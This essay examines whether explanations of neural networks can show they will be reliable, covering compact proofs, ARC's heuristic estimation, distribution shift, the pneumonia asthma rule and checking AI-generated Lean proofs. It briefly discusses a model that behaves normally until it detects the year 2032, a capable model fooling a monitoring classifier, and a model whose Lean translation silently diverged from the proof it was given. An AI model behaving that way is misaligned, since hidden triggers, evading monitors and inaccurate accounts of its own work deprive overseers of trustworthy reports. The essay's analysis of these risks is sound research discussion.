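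Physicists can rely on the ideal gas law because they know roughly where it fails, such as at high pressure, and have better equations for those conditions. Nobody has a comparable list of the positions in which a short account of AlphaZero fails. Schut and colleagues' method helps to find some of them, since it looks for plans that are common in AlphaZero's games and rare in human ones. But the method also idealises, because it assumes that each concept is a single direction in the activations and that one concept is enough to explain a plan. It would miss any concept that doesn't fit these assumptions, so grandmasters would never be shown that concept.

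## Can an explanation show that a system will be right on new inputs?

People usually judge a system's reliability by testing it and counting its mistakes. A system with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a system that answers a million questions a day could still make 1,000 mistakes daily. Showing with the same confidence that it fails at most once in a million questions takes about three million tests without a mistake.

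The calculation also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the system will receive in use. The image model that recognised fish by anglers' fingers could pass 3,000 tests on anglers' photographs, but this would be no evidence that it could recognise fish in the water. If one in a million inputs from the test source is of a certain type, 3,000 tests will probably not include any. But if that type makes up a tenth of the inputs in use and the system always gets it wrong, the failure rate will be at least 10%.

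Researchers call such a difference between inputs a *distribution shift*. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) focuses on failures that are too rare to find by testing but become much more likely after a shift. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

An explanation might help because it can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the AI safety research organisation where Hilton works, studies this problem. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a program checks a model's outputs and raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one output in a million, and the three are independent, the alarm will sound for one output in 10¹⁸. Measuring this rate directly would take about 10¹⁸ tests, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only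 about three million.

The reduction in testing depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. Three million tests would rarely turn up enough cases to check this, so independence has to be established from knowledge of how the model and the alarm program work.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

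*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove that the transformers reach a certain accuracy. Each transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no blocks of neurons. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points, and the transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

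They analysed one network in detail and confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. In the sequence 20, 18, 5, 3, the number 20 gets about 92% of the attention. The hardest sequences contain several numbers just below the largest. In a sequence with 20 and three copies of 19, 20's share falls to 53%.

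A proof in this framework consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by how many arithmetic operations the program performs. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works.

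A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Take the sequence 7, 12, 30, 20, where the largest number is 30 and the last is 20. If the network is right on every sequence made of 30, 20 and copies of 7, and on every sequence made of 30, 20 and copies of 12, it must also be right on the original, because a mixture of 7 and 12 falls between these cases. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

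Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For instance, they treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst case for the whole group. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
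| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without combining related terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how the proof handles sums. Suppose two parts of a network add 10*y* and −10*y* to a score, where *y* is 0 or 1. The contributions always cancel. But taking the worst case for each part separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it lets *y* be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. Someone who knows that both parts depend on *y* can combine them before taking the worst case. A method of this kind doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove, without making the proof noticeably longer.

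They conclude that a short proof with a tight bound is a sign of real understanding. As evidence, they counted how many numbers must still be measured under each strategy after using the explanation. Checking every sequence leaves about a billion, the second strategy about 16,000, and the shorter ones 4,000 to 8,000. Proofs of the same length also gave tighter bounds for networks that more closely fitted the simplified description of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation, however it was found.

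The proofs assume that all sequences are equally likely, so their guarantees can fail if the distribution of inputs changes. On average, the networks reliably copy only numbers from about 7 upwards. This hardly affects their accuracy, since only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of smaller numbers. But it could matter a lot to someone who used such a network to find the highest of four dice. That person could predict the problem from the explanation without testing the network on dice, and could also use the method to calculate a new bound for the new inputs.

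### Unexplained noise

Every explanation of these networks leaves out small irregularities in the weights. An ablation replaces these irregularities with an average or zero, but a proof must allow for the values that would cause the most error.

Assuming the worst case makes the bounds much too pessimistic. Suppose an explanation ignores 10,000 small terms, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.01. In the worst case, they all change the score in the same direction, for a total of 100. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 1. The worst-case bound therefore can't guarantee a right answer that leads by 20 points, even though a change of about 1 would not overturn it.

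Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the tables of weights that determine attention. The actual error was small, but the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger, so the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their networks have only one layer, so the problem is likely to be worse in a language model.

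### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC funded the research on compact proofs but doesn't think proofs will work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs fail because it is hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, because they know of no reason any digit should be favoured, but nobody has proved it.

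ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks. A *heuristic explanation* lists the structure that someone has found and treats everything else as random. In the example with 10,000 terms, the estimated total error would be about 1, and it could be revised if someone later found that the terms push the total in the same direction. ARC's heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But unlike a proved bound, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

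To measure how good such an explanation is, ARC uses *surprise accounting*. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so guessing one coin toss correctly carries 1 bit. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the things in the explanation that happened to work out by chance. Suppose that a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. With no explanation, each right answer counts as a lucky coin toss, which is 1 bit, so the total is 1,000 bits. If a 200-bit explanation makes each right answer 99% likely, each answer adds only log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits, or 14.5 bits for all 1,000, and the total falls to 214.5 bits.

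A table listing all 1,000 answers would also account for them, but it would take 1,000 bits and save none. It would give no reason to expect a right answer to question 1,001. ARC accepts a table as an adequate explanation only if no other explanation has a lower total, which might be true for a network that had memorised unrelated facts.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations, even though its gates look random.

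| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns mean that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so the last gate computes "A or not A", which is always true. The pattern of NOT gates seemed almost worthless until someone also noticed the pattern of ANDs and ORs. An explanation of a network could similarly be mostly complete and still predict little, so slow progress on this measure doesn't mean researchers are on the wrong track.

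### How far this gets with trained networks

ARC counts a trained network as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the network. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, as test cases for this standard. Most of the published analysis concerns networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

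The smallest of these has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers. ARC divided all possible inputs into six regions in which the network's output follows a simple formula, and checked each region. The checks used about 40 bits, and a few arithmetic operations gave an estimated error rate of 1 in 13,000. Estimating it that closely by testing would have taken tens of thousands of tests. ARC also thinks it has "more-or-less" fully understood a network with 32 weights, but is less sure of this.

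ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead. It found some that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one item is left out. The second kind helps because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the largest of those that remain. For example, leaving 9 out of the list 5, 9, 7 gives 7. ARC used this idea to build a better network by hand, which is right 99% of the time.

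But most of the 16 neurons in the trained network connect to one another too densely to analyse this way, and ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. By the standards of most interpretability research, several clearly labelled neurons and a working imitation would be a success, but they did not show how often the network is right. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the precision of random testing on this network using the same amount of computation.

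Since 2025, ARC's main goal has been to match random testing with estimates made from a network's weights. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that makes such an estimate at least as accurate as one from the same amount of testing. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can use it. If this works, judging a network's reliability would not require anyone to understand its procedure.

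The estimates have to follow from the network's structure, which rules out generalising from examples alone. Suppose that an algorithm estimates a network's average output as 0, and then the output turns out to be 1 on a hundred inputs. ARC's algorithm should change its estimate only for those hundred inputs until an explanation gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere, although most people would conclude that the output is usually 1. This is the right approach to a model that might behave differently in 2032, even if it seems perverse when the inputs are typical.

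*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) reports ARC's first clear success. The method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and calculates from the weights how each layer changes them, without running the network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method was more accurate than testing across a very wide range of computing budgets, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many operations, though it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the programs.

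ARC's method did even better on rare events. A million tests can't measure the rate of something that happens once in 100 million cases. With a similar amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated such rates to within 30%.

However, all these networks had random weights, so they had not learned anything. Training creates relationships between activations that the method ignores. ARC hopes to track these relationships by building up the explanation as the network trains. In 2025 it reported partial progress for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

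The approach also assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. ARC's formal version of this idea is the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a type of random network as a good setting for studying it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director says the assumption that surprising behaviour always has an explanation is very likely true. He thinks a second assumption, that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, is less than 50% likely to be true. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

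### Predicting what a network will do after a shift

A more direct approach is to look inside a network while it processes familiar inputs, predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and check the prediction. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is acceptable.

The training examples fit two rules. Under the *counting* rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the *nesting* rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. Li and colleagues left strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule, out of the training examples and used 1,000 of them as the unfamiliar inputs.

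All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, most followed one of the two rules fairly consistently, but a third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the unacceptable ones. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. Two findings support this. Other networks passed through a similar stage, and the rule survived only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network.

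Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a network would follow by looking for attention heads that distinguish positions where more brackets have been closed than opened. Only the nesting rule requires this information. Networks with a head that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones.

An ablation that forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions had opposite effects on different networks. Networks with heads that always focused on the positions with too many closing brackets became worse at the nesting rule, as expected, but networks with heads that switched their focus depending on how the string ended unexpectedly became better at it. Having the second kind of head predicts that a network will follow the nesting rule, even though the head itself makes the network worse at it. This kind of head may be a side effect of learning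 the rule, or it may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A part can therefore look unimportant in every ordinary test and still matter a lot when the inputs change. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings and fail on unfamiliar ones.

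A similar pattern appeared in 79 networks that turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front gives the right question, because they are the same verb. The two rules give different results for "The dogs that do wait will bark", where moving the first auxiliary produces the incorrect "Do the dogs that wait will bark?" Networks with a head that focused on the main auxiliary usually moved the right verb in new sentences, but ablating those heads made almost no difference.

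These experiments show that researchers can sometimes predict how a network will behave after a shift without correctly explaining its mechanism. But the experimenters had trained hundreds of networks and knew which rules to look for. Someone studying a single large language model has neither advantage. A correlation can also stop holding in a new kind of network, and researchers can't tell when to expect this unless they know why the correlation held.

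Causal explanations have had some success with new inputs too. Li and colleagues cite research by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors better than other features did after the inputs shifted. They also cite Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who used attention patterns to design an input that would fool a model, much as a visual illusion fools a person. But Dan Friedman and colleagues reported in 2023 that simplified versions of a transformer could match the original closely on familiar inputs and less closely on new kinds of input.

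Someone who can perfectly predict a network's output still needs to know what the network is for to judge whether that output is right. Accepting ")(" is a mistake if the user is checking computer code, but correct if the user only wants to know whether there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The training examples fit both purposes, so the user has to say which one applies.

### Does the explanation have to be complete?

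Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Barez and colleagues distinguish *ambitious* interpretability, which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, from *pragmatic* interpretability, which works on particular safety problems and measures progress on simpler stand-in tasks. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for the pragmatic approach in 2025.

The difficulty of explaining 432 weights is a good reason to be pragmatic, and partial explanations have already proved useful. For example, researchers could see from CLIP's word-reading neurons that a paper label could fool it, without understanding the whole model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should use explanations in this way, to design tests for failures that existing tests would miss. It discusses a translation model with an internal signal that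 might represent either a person's gender or their profession as a stand-in for gender. Both interpretations can fit the same data, but they lead to different predictions for unfamiliar sentences, such as those about people in professions unusual for their gender.

ARC thinks the ambitious side has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The main argument for a complete explanation is that the part a partial one leaves out could cause the failure that matters. The bracket networks that fell back on the first symbol are a small example, if Li and colleagues are right about the cause. The leftover circuit had no detectable effect on familiar strings, so an explanation could have left it out and still predicted every answer on those strings, but the circuit determined the answers on unfamiliar ones. A model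 that waits for 2032 would present the same problem, with more at stake. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

A system is probably right on most of the inputs that an explanation of it doesn't cover. The 34-million-operation proof for networks that find the largest of four numbers fails to cover 4.7% of sequences, but the networks get only about 0.08% wrong, so they answer roughly 58 of every 59 uncovered sequences correctly. However, the proof doesn't show which one they get wrong. Researchers can find out by running the networks on the uncovered sequences when the task is this small, but a language model would have far too many uncovered inputs to check.

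Partial explanations are therefore much more useful for showing that a system will fail than for showing that it won't. Researchers can predict a failure from a single mechanism that leads to a wrong answer, and confirm it with a test. To rule out a failure, they have to account for every way it could happen.

Ruling out some failures takes much less than a complete explanation. Thompson and Layzell could largely rule out slow drift in the evolved chip by understanding how the input reset the circuit, without understanding how the circuit measured time. A network might have a similar bottleneck, such as a single connection through which all information about some topic has to pass. Researchers would still have to show that the information has no other route, and such routes can easily exist, as the backup attention heads in language models show.

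They would also have to define the failure precisely. Gross and colleagues' method works for any performance measure with a formal definition, such as how often a model correctly names the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful or misleading answer. ARC suggests training another AI system to recognise catastrophic outputs, then estimating how often it would raise an alarm. The estimate would depend on that second system, and ARC acknowledges that a more capable model might learn to fool it.

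## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a system?

Few systems in use come with a proof of their accuracy, so people have to decide when to rely on one. The best-known case of an explanation helping them decide comes from medicine.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum.

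Another model consisted of readable rules, and one rule implied that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

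More accuracy testing on the same records could not reveal the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same care. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go to intensive care, but 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is right about the patients in the records. If a hospital sent such patients home because of this prediction, 25% of them would die, a figure that appears nowhere in the data.

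The researchers knew ways to repair a network's predictions for asthma, such as retraining it without those patients. But they rejected the networks and chose logistic regression because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women received more aggressive treatment, a network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Nobody had seen the asthma rule in a network. The readable model had learned it from the same data, so the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too.

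Someone who suspected the asthma problem could have found it without reading any model, by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. But a dangerous pattern may depend on a combination of facts. One of the datasets recorded 46 facts about each patient, so there are 1,035 pairs to check.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on that dataset, which covered 14,199 patients. It adds up separate contributions:

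log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + contributions from ten pairs of facts

The log-odds is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of death. Each *f* is a curve that doctors can look at and redraw. The model again learned that asthma lowers the risk, and it learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers in the 1990s had not noticed the last two problems, although they also had readable models.

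The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. Other curves are harder to judge. For instance, the risk jumps slightly at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest this may be because retirement changes people's activity or health insurance. This is a guess, and an expert could probably think of a similar story for many curves. Doctors might therefore miss a harmful pattern that agreed with their expectations.

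### Experiments with users

Caruana and colleagues were experts looking for faults, whereas most people who use a model are trying to complete a task. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps such users. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight, but kept its predictions the same for all but one of the test apartments.

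The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. Participants who saw the model's weights had enough information to notice this, but in the first experiment they corrected the prediction less than participants who saw no weights. A difference that large would occur by chance about three times in 1,000.

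| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correcting the large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model | Better with visible weights than in the first two experiments |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse with visible weights, but the gap almost disappeared with the warning |

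Seeing the weights helped people guess what the two-fact model would predict. It did not make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though copying its predictions would have made them more accurate on average. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact model's weights said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw only the larger model's predictions were in that model, but they didn't follow it more closely.

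Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd layout. The results of the third and fourth experiments fit this explanation. However, the evidence about large errors comes from only two unusual apartments. The one with three bathrooms was invented, so it had no true price. For the one with two bathrooms, showing the weights made no reliable difference to how far people departed from the prediction, although people who saw them estimated the price less accurately.

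In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied people who worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. On three datasets, people did better with the system's help than either the people or the system did alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

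Earlier studies had found that explanations helped only when the system alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that a system is right with probability *q*, a person is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated. If an explanation persuades the person to accept one more recommendation, chosen regardless of whether it is right, the expected change in the number of right answers is

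*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*.

If a system is right 80% of the time and a person 50%, the person gets three more answers right on average by accepting the system's answer in ten more cases. If both are right 80% of the time, accepting more of the system's answers brings no gain on average. An explanation that only persuades people to accept more answers can therefore improve results in an experiment where the system is more accurate than they are, without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

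These experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found much the same with language models. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also made people less likely to accept an incorrect answer.

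### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

A chatbot's explanation is usually an argument that its answer is right. Readers can check the argument's steps or follow its links, so it can be useful even when it doesn't reflect how the model produced the answer. But it gives them little help in predicting when the model will next be wrong.

The asthma rule was a faithful explanation but not a convincing one. Doctors could see that the model used the rule and that nobody should act on it. If the developers had instead trained a system to write explanations that doctors found reasonable, it might have mentioned a patient's age and normal temperature and left out the asthma. The doctors would then not have known that the model was using a bad rule.

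A faithful explanation isn't enough either. The weights shown in the apartment experiments were the model itself, and people still missed the error. The different outcome in the pneumonia study could have several causes. The auditors there had medical knowledge, examined the whole model before anyone used it, and expected to find faults, while users in the apartment experiments were laypeople who judged one case at a time. No experiment here has separated these causes, but the warning in the fourth experiment suggests a sensible way for auditors and users to divide the work. An auditor can study the model's weights, find that it overvalues bathrooms, and briefly warn users about apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

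Auditors, too, can inspect only so much of a model. Caruana and colleagues also trained a readable model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 contributions to inspect. They examined only the six largest contributions for each of three patients.

### Relying on a track record

Some philosophers argue that people can have good reason to rely on a system without understanding how it works. The ethicist Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments backed by plausible theories have also turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore thinks it matters more to test a system's accuracy carefully for a specific use than to explain its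 predictions.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a related view of computer simulations in 2018, which they call *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The researcher doesn't have to follow the calculation, but does need evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence:

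- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- tests of whether the results hold up when the assumptions change
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

This is a reasonable account of why people trust weather forecasts and engineering simulations. It is harder to apply to learned procedures, because nobody wrote equations for the network to solve. The network's builders can compare its outputs with measurements, but they have no specification to check its internal steps against.

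The usual objection to reliabilism is that a good record is weak evidence of how a system will perform once conditions change. In the pneumonia case, using the model would have changed the conditions. Its record depended on hospitals giving intensive care to patients with asthma, and would have stopped applying as soon as hospitals used the model to decide who got that care.

London could answer that the records tested how well the model predicts deaths under existing care, but the hospitals wanted to use it to choose the care. That use needs its own test, and the researchers did intend to run a clinical trial. A large enough trial might have exposed the fault, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. Reading the rule exposed the fault before anyone was at risk. So even someone who thinks reliability should be judged by tests can use explanations to find out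 which tests are needed and which are too dangerous to run.

### What the people affected are owed

Evidence that a system is reliable may satisfy a hospital or a bank but not the person whose case the system decides. Someone who is refused a loan may accept that the bank's system is right 95% of the time and still want to know whether it was wrong about her. To find out, she needs to know what the system based its decision on. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions by algorithms.

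The readable model of hospital readmissions shows what such information could do. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning within 30 days. The four largest contributions came from the number of earlier hospital stays, counted over different periods, and together added about 1.11 to the patient's log-odds. If those counts came from someone else's file, and correcting them brought the four contributions back to the average, the prediction would fall to about 82%. The explanation therefore shows the patient which records to check. It doesn't show how to become healthier, because the model finds associations and not causes. For example, staying away from the hospital would lower the patient's score but wouldn't treat any illness.

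The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold machines to a higher standard of explanation than human decision-makers. We accept a judge's reasons for a ruling without asking how the judge's neurons produced it. Zerilli later defended explanations of AI decisions that people can easily interpret, even if they don't fully match what the network computes.

The comparison is fair about the level of detail, but a judge's reasons do more than satisfy the losing side. A higher court can reject them, and people can expect the judge to apply them again in a similar case. If a system's stated reasons don't influence its decisions, appealing against them is pointless, because a person who gets the stated problem corrected might receive the same decision with a new reason. An explanation for someone affected by a decision can therefore leave out most of the network's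 computation, but every factor it names must have affected the decision.

### Checking the answer instead

Sometimes people can check an answer without trusting or understanding the procedure that produced it. If a network gives 83 × 97 as a factorization of 8,051, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, even if the network guessed.

OpenAI's release of mathematical research on 6 October 2026 is a much larger example. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems. The resulting manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and many include a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker rejects a proof if any step does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

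About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on human readers to check them, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

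Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Publishing them matters for reliabilism too, since outsiders can't work out a system's track record from its successes alone.

Human checking is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant and one that was verified in Lean. Some of the papers are very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have thrown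 it away as a journal editor. For a paper like that, a Lean proof could establish that the theorem is true but leave mathematicians with no idea why.

A Lean check also covers less than it may seem to. People still have to confirm that the theorem, as written in Lean, means what mathematicians think it means. And the check applies to the Lean proof, which may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple claim:

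*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

GPT-6 Astra was asked to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof factors an expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorization is (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², which is never negative in the range in question. The model's Lean proof used the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was sound.

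Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids that OpenAI announced in September. In one place, the paper states a bound on a function's size that uses four extra derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean proof needs five. Anyone who wants to reuse the paper's stronger bound therefore can't rely on the Lean check. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, the written proof would not describe the Lean proof, much as a chain of thought can fail to describe the computation it accompanies.

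People outside a company also can't check its system's output if they can't see it. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Where nobody can check the answer

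Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a proof, unlike most answers from AI systems, contains everything needed to check it. Checking a predicted protein shape against the real one requires the laboratory work that the prediction was supposed to save. Similarly, checking a summary of a long document thoroughly means reading the document. For advice on whether to change careers, people don't agree on what a right answer would be.

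Predictions that guide decisions are also hard to check. If a doctor sends a patient home because a model predicts a 5% risk of death, and the patient survives, nobody learns whether the estimate was right, since most patients with a 25% risk would also survive. A hospital can compare predictions with outcomes across thousands of patients, but it sees each patient under only one treatment. The doctor needed to know what would have happened to the patients with asthma if they had gone home, and the hospital can't observe that.
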